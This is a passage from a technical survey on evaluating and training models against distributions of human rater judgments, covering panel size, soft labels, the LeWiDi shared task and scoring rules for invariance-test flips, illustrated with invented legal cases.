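The divisor is $K-1$ because the spread within a panel is, on average, $(K-1)/K$ of the spread in the population. The correction therefore needs at least two raters per pair. It can make the score for a single pair negative, so only the average over many pairs is meaningful. For example, if two of five raters want a change and the model predicts 0.3, the raw score is 0.01, the correction is 0.06 and the corrected score is −0.05.

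The inflation is the same on average for all models tested on the same pairs, so it does not favour any of them. But it distorts comparisons between test sets with different panel sizes, and it makes a good model look faulty. The correction cannot remove the effect of careless answers, because they change the share that the panel is estimating.

### More pairs or more raters

A tester with money for 2,500 answers could assign one rater to each of 2,500 pairs or 50 raters to each of 50 pairs. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this choice by simulation because no public dataset has enough raters and items to try every combination. They fitted probability distributions to real ratings, including ratings of toxic comments, and generated new raters and items from them. One simulated model answered from the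 same distribution as the raters, and the other answered from a disturbed version of it. A good test should show that the undisturbed model is better.

For many common measures, they found that 5 to 10 answers per item were not enough to detect the difference between models reliably. When the measure was the average distance between a model's answers and the raters', using a fixed budget to collect more answers on fewer items helped, up to 100 answers per item. Even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item. When the measure was how many items the better model won, adding items worked better, because a small change in the raters' average seldom changes which model is closer to it.

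These results come from simulated models, one of them nearly perfect, and Homan and colleagues chose the distributions partly by eye. Each simulated model also gives as many answers per item as the raters do, so part of the gain from more answers comes from averaging out the models' own resampling noise. A tester can get that part by running a model more often, without paying more raters.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) gives the opposite advice for a different task. When people rated systems' outputs directly, one rating on each of $n$ documents gave more stable results than two ratings on each of $n/2$. The comparison included at most two ratings per document, but the result makes sense if the tester wants only an average over all items, because each new item adds information about both the items and the raters, while a second rating of an old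 item adds less.

For relevance labels too, spreading the raters over more pairs gives a more precise average. Suppose the change share averages 0.3 across pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 from pair to pair. If 2,500 different raters each give one answer, the standard error of the average is about 0.009 with one rater on each of 2,500 pairs, and about 0.03 with 50 raters on each of 50 pairs. But to judge single flips, the tester needs the 50 raters per pair, because one rater gives almost no information about whether 51 or 99 people in a hundred would disagree with a particular flip.

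Homan and colleagues treated every answer as if it came from a new person, but in practice the same raters answer many pairs. If five raters each judge 100 pairs about parenthood, the test set contains 500 answers but only five people's views of parenthood. If Miriam is one of the five, adding pairs will not average out her views. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for this. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the simulation tracked raters across items. On a toxicity dataset, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches.

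### Which groups the panel contains

More raters reduce random error, but a large panel with the wrong mix of people gives a precise estimate of the wrong share. If $w_g$ is the weight of group $g$ and $s_g$ the share of that group who call a feature irrelevant, the label is

$$s = \sum_g w_g s_g$$

Giving the ten carers among Anika's raters as much total weight as the other 90 lowered the share from 0.70 to 0.52. If carers make up half of the population, the lower figure is probably closer to the population's view, but it depends heavily on ten people, and its standard error rises from about 0.05 to 0.08. Recruiting more carers would have been better.

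Changing a panel's make-up or weighting can change a soft label even if the groups have the same average rating. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Two men chose the second point and two chose the middle one. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups average 2.5, but half the women and none of the men found the comment entirely inoffensive. Ratings from eight people are not evidence about men and women in general.

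We can also learn little about any one member from differences between groups. Most of the carers thought that Anika's nursing mattered, but assuming this of a particular carer would be wrong three times in ten. Inferring a person's view from her group's average is an example of the ecological fallacy.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group membership helps a model predict individual raters' answers. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans and a model with a separate component for each rater. Adding components for the raters' gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions, and assigning raters to groups at random worked about as well. However, the model had already learned from each rater's past answers, so group membership may have added no new information.

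*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) removed that doubt by also predicting the ratings of people the model had never seen. The study trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, on five rating tasks, including politeness, offensiveness and the safety of conversations. For raters in the training data, giving the model their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, and identifying each rater improved them far more. For new raters, the demographic information made almost no difference. The gain from demographics among raters in the training data came mainly from those with a unique combination of attributes, which let the model identify them. The study covered only ratings of texts, and its main experiments used a single small model. An attitude closer to the question, such as a rater's view of the bail system, might predict ratings better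 than demographics do.

A tester whose panel has too few raters from some group, such as Black raters, has to recruit more of them rather than have a language model answer in their place. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the answers that 23 openly available models predicted with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. For instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, the profile had little effect on average. But it moved predictions closer to the real answers of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness.

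## Soft labels and other ways to train on disagreement

A tester who has kept the answers of a good panel of raters can use them to train a model as well as to test one. The trained model might predict how people would label unlabelled pairs, or learn to be less certain where people disagree. NLP researchers call this learning with disagreement, and their methods differ in how much of the raters' answers they use in training.

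Suppose ten raters say whether Anika's nursing job should affect the verdict. Seven say no and three say yes. The model reads both versions of the case and outputs $q$, its probability for the answer "no difference".

### Cross-entropy against the soft label

Training adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the output fits the target badly. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss. If the tester stores the majority's answer as a gold label, the loss for this item is $-\ln q$. If the tester stores the soft label, each answer counts in proportion to its share:

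$$L = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

| Model's $q$ | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

The hard-label loss keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. The soft-label loss is lowest at $q = 0.70$, the share of raters who chose "no difference". A model that outputs 0.9 will therefore move up if it trains on the hard label and down if it trains on the soft one. In both cases, its most likely answer would still be "no difference".

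Even a perfect prediction has a soft-label loss of 0.611 here, which is the entropy of the raters' answers and is zero only when they are unanimous. Training can reduce only the rest of the loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the gap between the raters' distribution and the model's. At $q = 0.9$, the KL divergence is 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, use this decomposition to argue that the soft label is the correct target wherever raters legitimately disagree. They also claim that the reverse divergence, which swaps the two distributions, is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the majority's answer. This is wrong, because either divergence is zero only when the distributions match, and in their own example of a 60–30–10 split that prediction has a reverse divergence of 0.51. They train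 with the ordinary divergence, so their experiments don't depend on this claim.

A model trained on soft labels can learn only the share of raters who gave each answer, not how many raters there were. A panel of 100 that split 70 to 30 would give the same soft label as these ten raters, although its share is much more reliable.

### Each answer as a separate example

The tester can instead copy the item ten times, label seven copies "no difference" and three "difference", and train with the ordinary hard-label loss. The average loss over the ten copies is

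$$\frac{7 \times (-\ln q) + 3 \times (-\ln(1-q))}{10}$$

which equals the soft-label loss. Both methods therefore aim at $q = 0.7$. One difference is that an item with 100 answers now counts ten times as much as an item with ten. Another is cost, since the training set grows with the number of answers.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, study two less compute-intensive versions that keep one copy of each item and can change its label between passes through the data. In multipass, the model trains on the ten answers one at a time in a shuffled order, so ten passes include seven "no difference" labels and three of the other label. In stochastic label sampling, the program draws a label at random on each pass, with a 70 percent chance of "no difference". Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that the expected loss under random sampling equals the soft-label loss.

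Only the noise in the training steps changes. By their formula, sampling adds $1 - (0.7^2 + 0.3^2) = 0.42$ to the average squared size of a step's signal on the item where raters split 7–3, and nothing on an item where they are unanimous. The model can't learn who gave which answer from any of these versions, because the copies don't name the raters.

### One output per rater

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) keeps track of who gave each label by treating each rater's answers as a separate task. The tasks share one internal representation of the text, but each rater has a separate output. For Anika's pair, the model has ten outputs and ten hard-label losses. Seven outputs learn to predict "no difference" and three learn to predict "difference". All the raters' labels train the shared representation, which helps when each rater has labelled only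 some of the items.

A model with one output per rater can identify who is likely to disagree, and the tester can combine the outputs for any subset of raters. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, describe two ways to do this, averaging the probabilities and counting each output's most likely answer. If seven of ten raters gave the same answer, and the model has learned that share but can't tell the raters apart, all ten outputs will be 0.7. Averaging then gives 0.7, which is right, but counting gives a unanimous 10–0.

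Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report that their model's uncertainty matched the raters' disagreement better than the uncertainty from traditional methods did. But the model has no output for raters who weren't in the training data. It also learns little about raters who answered only a few questions, and it learns a rater's careless habits as easily as their actual views.

With hundreds of raters, training a separate model for each takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that takes less, which is to group raters who tend to agree and train one model per group. It reports better results from this than from majority labels or from modelling each rater. For relevance judgments, though, grouping would again lose the dissent of a rater like Miriam, who may agree with her group about everything except parenthood.

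### Drawing a jury from the raters

A model that predicts each rater's answer does not determine whose answers should count, so jury learning has the user choose. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts a rater's answer from the text, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to. The user specifies the characteristics of the jurors, typically twelve. The system draws raters who fit, predicts their answers to the new item and combines them into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up, then reports the median result and how often the juries disagreed.

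Suppose the three raters who thought that Anika's nursing mattered all look after ageing relatives, the other seven don't, and the model has learned this pattern from other pairs. The model would then predict that a jury of four carers and eight others votes 8 to 4 for "no difference". If the tester replaces three of the others with carers, the predicted vote becomes 7 to 5 the other way. The system can search for the smallest change in the jury that reverses a result, which shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors.

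Gordon and colleagues tested the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts one rating for everybody. The error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individual raters. For 550 comments with ten raters each, the error in predicting the panel's average rating fell from 0.41 to 0.27.

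They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of these juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the pool of raters would have supplied, and they changed the classifier's verdict on 14 percent of comments. The make-up of the jury therefore affects the verdicts, though this result can't show that the new verdicts were better.

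Jury learning needs more data about raters than the other methods do. The tester must have recorded every rater characteristic used to define a jury seat, and the system does not fill seats from a group with too few members. The toxicity dataset had 17,280 raters who labelled at least 20 comments each, far more than any panel that has judged relevance. The system also predicts the jurors' votes, so no juror has considered the case.

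| Method | What the model learns from a 7–3 item | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "No difference" | The three dissenting answers |
| Soft label | 70% and 30% | Who dissented, and how many people answered |
| Separate examples | Seven answers and three answers | Who dissented |
| One output per rater | Each rater's answer | The views of people outside the panel |
| Jury | Each rater's answer and groups | What real jurors would say after reading the case |

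### How the simple methods compare

The largest comparison so far favours the two simplest ways of keeping disagreement, soft labels and separate examples. Kurniawan and colleagues used 14 methods to train small language models and a larger one, Llama 3 8B, on six datasets. They scored the models with six measures, which gave 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Soft labels and separate examples each beat majority labels in 68 of these, and one or the other was among the best methods in about 90 percent. The more complex methods included using one output per rater, giving more weight to items whose raters usually side with the majority, and training directly on the measure used to score the model.

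With the larger model, separate examples did better than soft labels on two datasets. Soft labels didn't catch up even with as many training steps, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that a large model gains from seeing one answer at a time, but they didn't test this.

In eight of the 78 combinations, neither simple method was among the best. Seven of those eight involved the same dataset, about 18,000 texts that experts had labelled for moral sentiment, which appeared in twelve combinations overall. Both simple methods still beat majority labels on that dataset every time, so the only doubt is whether a more elaborate method does better on moral material.

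In another dataset, from a legal charity in Australia, practising lawyers read people's descriptions of their problems and chose which of 33 areas of law applied. They agreed only modestly. Kurniawan and colleagues then showed 18 lawyers the outputs of two methods at a time and asked which was more accurate. Among the 13 methods trained on the larger model, soft labels ranked first, majority labels fourth and separate examples eighth. Each pair of methods got only about eight judgments, so the ranking is rough, but it suggests that lawyers don't always prefer the method with the best scores.

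Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on three datasets: sentence pairs for natural language inference with 100 raters each, texts rated for politeness with about seven raters each, and hard-to-classify images with 50 raters each. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the raters' distribution on all three. Accuracy against the majority answer rose from 51.8 to 55.3 percent on the sentence pairs and did not change reliably on the others. The paper gives 32 percent as the average reduction in KL divergence, but that is the figure for the images alone. Calculated from the paper's reported values, the reduction is 13 percent for the sentence pairs, 16 percent for politeness and about 20 percent on average across the three datasets.

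As expected, training a model on the raters' distribution made it match that distribution more closely. The more useful finding is that accuracy did not fall. The results don't support the claim that the distribution is the correct target, since the same training would reproduce a distribution full of careless answers just as faithfully.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared soft-label training with the two sampling methods, using the same target for each. Their data were 10,000 images of animals and vehicles with many human labels each. When the models trained on the full distributions, the choice between soft and sampled labels made no detectable difference. The average loss was 0.505 with sampled labels and 0.510 with soft labels, compared with 0.728 with majority labels.

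With only 5 to 50 labels per image, the methods that show the model one label at a time did better than soft labels in every comparison. At five labels, the loss was 0.560 with random sampling and 0.586 with soft labels. One explanation is that a soft label from five people is a poor estimate, and the model can fit it too closely. The evidence is weak, because there were only five runs per setting and no single result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers also sampled the small panels from large ones and used pictures, where most disagreement comes from blurry images rather than differences in values.

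In a third experiment, drawing a new random answer as each item's label on every pass gave a loss of 0.503. Keeping the same answer for 50 passes raised the loss to 0.669, most of the way to the result for majority labels.

A tester who wants to train on disagreement should therefore begin with soft labels or sampled answers, and use a per-rater model only when it matters who disagreed. Training on disagreement may also make models fairer. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) found that it did so in some configurations, without any step aimed at reducing bias.

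### The LeWiDi shared task

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same data and the organisers score them on examples the teams have not seen. It has run in 2021, 2023 and 2025. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, for which 53 people registered and 15 teams submitted predictions.

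It had two tracks. In the first, systems predicted the distribution of answers to each item, and in the second, they predicted each named rater's answer. For Anika's pair, a system in the first track would try to output 70–30, and a system in the second would try to identify the three people who dissented.

The organisers chose four datasets. The sarcasm set has responses to imagined situations, rated from 1 to 6. The irony set has replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, which raters marked as ironic or not. In the paraphrase set, the same four people rated each pair of questions from −5 to 5 for similarity in meaning and explained their ratings. The last set is the first round of VariErr NLI by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, whose raters also explained their ratings.

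Earlier editions scored distributions by cross-entropy, which the organisers dropped because an earlier analysis had found that it behaves counterintuitively. The new measures are all zero for a perfect prediction:

- The Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. If raters split 70–30 and the system predicts 90–10, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.
- The Wasserstein distance, for answers on a scale, also counts how far the misplaced share would have to move. Suppose 70 percent of raters say "no difference", 30 percent say "some weight" and nobody says "change the verdict". A system that wrongly moves 30 percent from "no difference" to "some weight" has a distance of 0.3. If it moves them to "change the verdict", two steps away, the distance is 0.6. The Manhattan distance is 0.6 in both cases.
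- The error rate is the share of raters whose answer the system gets wrong.
- The normalised absolute distance, again for scales, is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings as a fraction of the scale's length.

The table gives the best score on each dataset, followed in brackets by the score of a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer or distribution. Sarcasm and paraphrase use the two measures for scales. The other two datasets use the Manhattan distance and the error rate, which the organisers adapted for inference to allow several labels.

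| Dataset | Items | Raters | Predicting the distribution | Predicting each rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 872 | 0.746 (1.170) | 0.156 (0.239) |
| Irony | 18,778 | 506 | 0.422 (0.518) | 0.289 (0.316) |
| Paraphrase | 500 | 4 | 0.983 (3.231) | 0.080 (0.362) |
| Inference | 500 | 4 | 0.233 (0.595) | 0.124 (0.345) |

Opt-ICL, which came first overall in both tracks, is a large language model trained on more than 40 other datasets with disagreement and then on each LeWiDi dataset. Its prompt for predicting a rater's answer includes as many of that rater's earlier answers as possible. DeMeVa, the runner-up in both tracks, also prompted a language model with examples of each rater's past answers. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding up these predictions gives competitive soft labels. The third-place team, twinhter, trained a much smaller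 model on pairs of a text and a rater, and had the best scores on both 500-item datasets. All three teams predicted individual raters' answers and built the distribution from those predictions.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the raters' past answers. Opt-ICL reports large gains from these examples and a negligible difference from demographic information, which fits what Orlikowski and colleagues found. Results for smaller models were more mixed, and one team reported gains from using raters' nationality and ethnicity.

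One team tested three ways of using several answers from a language model. Averaging the answers and taking a majority vote both reliably helped. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the answer that a scoring step ranks highest, works well in mathematics but did not reliably help here. A likely reason is that a scorer can check a mathematical proof step by step but cannot tell from a text about a family quarrel whether people would split 70–30 or 50–50 over it.

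The irony results leave much room for improvement. With two possible answers, a Manhattan distance of 0.422 means that the predicted share was off by about 0.21. Some of this error comes from the small panels, which had about five raters per item. If the true share is 0.3, even a perfect prediction would be at an average Manhattan distance of about 0.35 from a random panel of five. In the rater track, Opt-ICL was the only system that did significantly better on irony than always guessing the most frequent answer. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new raters.

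### The best method depends on the measure

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, scored five rater-aware models on the four LeWiDi datasets, using the official measures and some additional ones. The ranking of the models changed with the measure, and even on a single measure no model was consistently best across the datasets.

Suppose raters split 55–45 in favour of "no difference", and model A predicts 90–10 while model B predicts 45–55. Model A matches the majority's answer and model B doesn't, but B is much closer to the raters' split, with a Manhattan distance of 0.2 against 0.7. Model A suits a tester who wants one answer per pair, and model B suits one who wants to know how divided people are.

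Measures that compare whole distributions can also give different impressions of the same prediction. Kurniawan and colleagues proposed soft accuracy, the share of the raters' distribution that the prediction covers. For a 70–30 split and a prediction of 90–10, this is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. A common alternative based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, scores the same prediction 0.95 out of 1. The two measures usually rank systems alike, but a reader who sees 0.95 will think the prediction is nearly perfect. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both and using soft accuracy when readers need to interpret the number. With two possible answers, soft accuracy is also one minus half the Manhattan distance, so it can be compared with LeWiDi's scores.

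Training a model directly on the measure used to score it doesn't reliably help. One LeWiDi team did this for irony and tied for first place in the distribution track, but it also enlarged its training data and combined several models. In experiments by Kurniawan and colleagues, training on soft labels or separate examples matched or beat training on the scoring measure in 23 of 26 combinations.

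### Split votes in court

Judges' split votes can also serve as soft labels. A Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights has seven judges, and its judgments record how many voted for and against finding a violation. A 5–2 vote can be stored as 71 percent and 29 percent, much like the answers of the ten raters. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) uses such votes to predict case outcomes and to study disagreement, difficulty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches the evidence).

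This is the closest legal work comes to soft labels for relevance. The raters are experts who have read the whole file, and a wrong answer has consequences. But the panel has only seven judges, so the standard error would be 0.17 if the true share were 0.7 and they voted independently. Judges also deliberate before they vote, so their votes are not independent.

The bigger difficulty is that judges vote on an outcome. A 5–2 vote doesn't show whether the two dissenters thought the applicant's age was irrelevant or gave it more weight than their colleagues did. To get a change share from votes, a researcher would need two cases that differ only in age, which real courts don't supply. Separate opinions may help, because a judge who writes that the applicant's youth should have counted has given a relevance judgment. Researchers would have to read these opinions as cautiously as the free answers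 in the ventilator survey, since a judge who doesn't mention a feature hasn't called it irrelevant.

### Training on relevance judgments

None of these studies trained a model on relevance judgments. The closest datasets are the moral sentiment one, which records the moral sentiments a text expresses, and the Australian one, where lawyers decided which areas of law applied to a problem. The raters did not judge whether a detail should change a verdict in either one.

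A small dataset may be enough. The paraphrase and inference sets had only about 2,000 answers each, and the best systems still did far better than the baseline. A tester could collect a similar number by asking five raters about each of 400 pairs. But relevance depends on the case, so a model might learn that raters usually call a defendant's occupation irrelevant and miss that it matters in the bribery case. The tester should check the model's predictions on features and types of case absent from training, as well as on new raters.

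Predicting relevance judgments is also a different skill from following them. A model could learn that 70 percent of people think Anika's nursing makes no difference and still flip in its own verdicts. Researchers would have to run invariance tests before and after training, on pairs the model had not trained on, to find out whether training on relevance judgments reduces flips that most people would reject.

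Such a model may not be accurate enough to fill in the irrelevance share for thousands of unrated pairs. In the irony results, even the winning system missed its panels' shares by about 0.2 on average. An error of that size could turn Anika's 0.70 into 0.50 or 0.90, which would considerably change how to interpret a flip. Until predictions improve, it is safer to use the model to find pairs on which people are likely to disagree and send those to raters first.

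## Scoring a model's flips against a distribution of relevance judgments

With a gold label, every flip on an invariance test counts as one error. If the tester keeps the distribution of raters' answers instead, there are several ways to score the model's flips, and a model that does well on one score can do badly on another.

Suppose two men with the same criminal record apply for bail on the same burglary charge, and the only difference is that the second is raising a small child. A judge has refused bail to the first. A hundred raters say how the child should affect the verdict on the second. In this invented panel, 70 say it should make no difference and 30 say he should get bail, so the irrelevance share $s$ is 0.7 and the change share $c$ is 0.3. The shares add up to 1 only because nobody chose the middle answer, that the child should count but not enough to change the verdict. The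 model then judges both applications, and $f$ is 1 if its verdict flips and 0 if it stays the same.

The one-sided score, the two-sided score, the probabilistic score and the flip rate for each rater were derived for this reference. The probabilistic score uses a published rule for grading forecasts to score flips, and the flip rate for each rater resembles published measures for individual annotators. The normalized excess cost, a published measure that weights mistakes by how much raters agree, serves as a comparison for the two-sided score.

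### The one-sided score

A rater who says that the child should make no difference is committed to the same verdict for both men, so a flip violates her judgment. A rater who calls the child relevant is not committed to a flip, because a relevant feature can be too weak to change a verdict. The one-sided score therefore charges a flip with the share of raters whose judgment it violates, and charges nothing for keeping the verdict:

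$$\text{one-sided score} = f \times s$$

In the bail pair, a flip costs 0.7, where a gold label would charge 1, and keeping the verdict costs 0.

The score doesn't count raters who give the feature a little weight, so a flip on Anika's nursing job is penalized only 0.70, although 88 of the 100 raters want the verdict kept. That is reasonable if the tester only wants to catch models that act on features people would exclude altogether. The bigger weakness is that a model that never changes its verdict always gets a perfect 0, so the one-sided score, like ordinary invariance tests, needs to be used alongside sensitivity tests.

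### The two-sided score

To charge for missed changes as well, the tester can count the raters who disagree with what the model did. If the model flips, it disagrees with everyone who did not want a change, a share of $1-c$. If it keeps its verdict, it disagrees with the share $c$ who did. The expected disagreement with a randomly chosen rater is

$$D = f(1-c) + (1-f)c$$

In the bail pair, $D$ is 0.3 if the model keeps its verdict and 0.7 if it flips. No model can get below 0.3, because the raters disagree and the model gives only one answer. This minimum, the disagreement floor, is the smaller of $c$ and $1-c$.

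The same formula gives the price of going against the majority. If $c$ is below one half, most raters want the verdict kept, and a flip costs $1-c = c + (1-2c)$. If $c$ is above one half, most want a change, and keeping the verdict costs $c = (1-c) + (2c-1)$. In both cases, a model that departs from the majority pays the floor plus an excess:

$$D = \min(c,\, 1-c) + |1-2c|$$

A model that follows the majority scores exactly the floor. A model that goes against the majority exceeds the floor by 0.4 in the bail pair, by 0.02 if 49 of 100 raters want a change, and by 0.98 if one does.

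So the majority's answer still scores best on every pair, and only the weight of a mistake changes. This score won't help a tester make room for Miriam's view, because a model that follows her gets a penalty 0.4 higher than one that follows the majority. The same property protects against prejudice. If five raters in a hundred want a longer sentence for a Black defendant, a model that gives one gets a penalty of 0.95 instead of 0.05.

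The table compares the two scores on four pairs. All the shares are invented, and only those for Anika's nursing come from the earlier example.

| Pair | $s$ | $c$ | One-sided, flip | Two-sided, keep | Two-sided, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking clock | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Child and bail | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Anika's nursing | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
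| Age and shoplifting | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the shoplifting pair, 60 raters give age some weight, but 90, including Ruth, want the same verdict. A label based on the majority's view of relevance would wrongly require a flip. The two-sided score instead uses the change share and gives a flip a penalty of 0.90.

The change share must also match the direction of the model's flip. If the model grants bail to the childless man and refuses the father, $f$ is 1 and the penalty is 0.7, although none of the hundred raters called for this flip. With two possible verdicts, the tester should ask raters the question twice, once for each verdict on the first application, and use the answers for the verdict the model gave.

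### Costs that depend on consensus

Classifiers, which sort items into categories, raise the same problem of weighting mistakes. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, argue that if ten annotators split 6–4 on whether a comment is toxic, either label is defensible, whereas a wrong label after a 10–0 vote is a clear failure. They give each item $i$ a number $\Delta_i$. Its sign shows the better label, and its size is the cost of choosing the other one. If $e_i$ is 1 when the classifier gets the item wrong and 0 otherwise, the normalized excess cost (NEC) is

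$$\text{NEC} = \frac{\sum_i |\Delta_i|\, e_i}{\sum_i |\Delta_i|}$$

With equal costs, this is the ordinary error rate. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average under either measure.

One of their choices for $\Delta$ is the vote margin, the difference between the two vote counts divided by the number of votes. In the bail pair it is (30 − 70)/100 = −0.4, so the penalty for a flip is 0.4, the same as the excess in the two-sided score. The size of the margin is always $|1-2c|$. NEC with vote margins is therefore the model's total excess over a set of pairs, divided by the largest possible total. If a model flipped on the bail pair but not the clock pair, its error rate over the two would be 50 percent and its NEC 0.4/1.4, or 29 percent.

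Their default choice is the logarithm of the odds, with one vote added to each side so that the result stays finite when raters are unanimous. The bail pair then gets a weight of $\ln(71/31) = 0.83$, and a pair on which one rater in 100 wants a change gets $\ln(100/2) = 3.91$. The second pair counts almost five times as much as the first, compared with about two and a half times under the vote margin. Log-odds also depend on the size of the panel. A unanimous panel of five gives 1.79 and a unanimous panel of 100 gives 4.62, while the vote margin is 1 for both. This makes log-odds attractive when some pairs have far fewer raters than others, because agreement among five people is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred.

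On a collection of 1.8 million online comments, a simple classifier got 5.3 percent wrong but had an NEC of only 1.8 percent, so most of its mistakes fell on comments that divided the annotators. On photographs of turkeys that annotators had checked for injuries, the error rate was 6.7 percent and the NEC was 4.2 percent. Error rate and NEC nevertheless ranked classifiers almost identically, with rank correlations of about 0.95 to 0.98. This agrees with the results of Bonagiri and colleagues on MT-Bench, where the systems kept the same order even though their scores changed.

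Kang and Mussmann also checked whether a language model's confidence could replace human votes. The rank correlation between the model's confidence and the annotators' margins was only 0.09 on 500 comments and 0.25 on 300 turkey photographs. A tester who wants consensus weights for relevance judgments should therefore collect human votes.

Kang and Mussmann warn that consensus may reflect shared bias, and that calling contested cases "low-cost" could excuse poor performance on cases that are hard because they affect people unlike most of the annotators. Relevance judgments carry the same risk. If raters split mainly over religious vows, the score penalizes flips on pairs about vows only lightly, to the detriment of people who care about vows. They recommend reporting who was on the panel and checking whether low agreement clusters around protected groups.

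### The probabilistic score

A model can also estimate how divided people are. The tester shows it both bail applications and its first verdict, and asks how likely a randomly chosen person is to want a different verdict for the father. The model states a probability $\varphi$. A rater's answer $y$ is 1 if she wants a change and 0 if she doesn't, and the model's error for that rater is $(\varphi - y)^2$. Averaged over all raters, the error is

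$$c(1-\varphi)^2 + (1-c)\varphi^2 = (\varphi - c)^2 + c(1-c)$$

If the model states 0.3, its error is 0.49 for each of the 30 raters who want a change and 0.09 for each of the other 70, which averages 0.21. The term $c(1-c)$, the variance of the raters' answers, is also 0.21 and does not depend on the model. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats this variance as the quantity a good model should track from item to item. The other term is zero only when $\varphi = c$.

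This is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Log loss, the cross-entropy used in training on soft labels, is also strictly proper. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports both because they penalise any departure from the annotators' full distribution. The Brier score suits small panels better, because a single vote for a change, even a misclick, makes log loss infinite for a model that gave a change probability 0.

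Some natural-looking alternatives, such as the plain distance $|\varphi - y|$, are not proper. The average distance is $c(1-\varphi) + (1-c)\varphi$, which for $c = 0.3$ is lowest at $\varphi = 0$. A model that correctly estimated that 30 percent of people want a change would therefore score best by reporting 0 percent.

| Stated $\varphi$ | Squared error | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
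| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A model that always states 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every pair, which looks good when the best possible error is 0.21. The tester should therefore subtract the best possible error, $c(1-c)$, and compare the remainder with that of a constant guess. Flat distributions produced a misleading result in *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which compares the distributions that a language model states with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia ranked second in closeness to the model because Mongolian answers were spread almost evenly over the options.

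High accuracy against majority labels also doesn't guarantee good estimates. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings of how severe bullying comments were. All five annotators chose the same level for only 4.1 percent of comments. Models with similar accuracy against the majority label differed greatly in how well they matched the annotators' distribution. Most of the possible improvement came from calibration, which adjusts a finished model's output probabilities without retraining it. A tester with a few hundred rated pairs could try calibrating a model's stated $\varphi$ in the same way, and should then score it on other pairs.

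*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses majority labels for questions where raters agree well, and otherwise compares the model's answers with the distribution of raters' labels, partly using the Brier score. This method needs a cut-off between agreement and disagreement, unlike the two-sided score, whose excess shrinks gradually as the vote gets closer.

### The judge who draws lots

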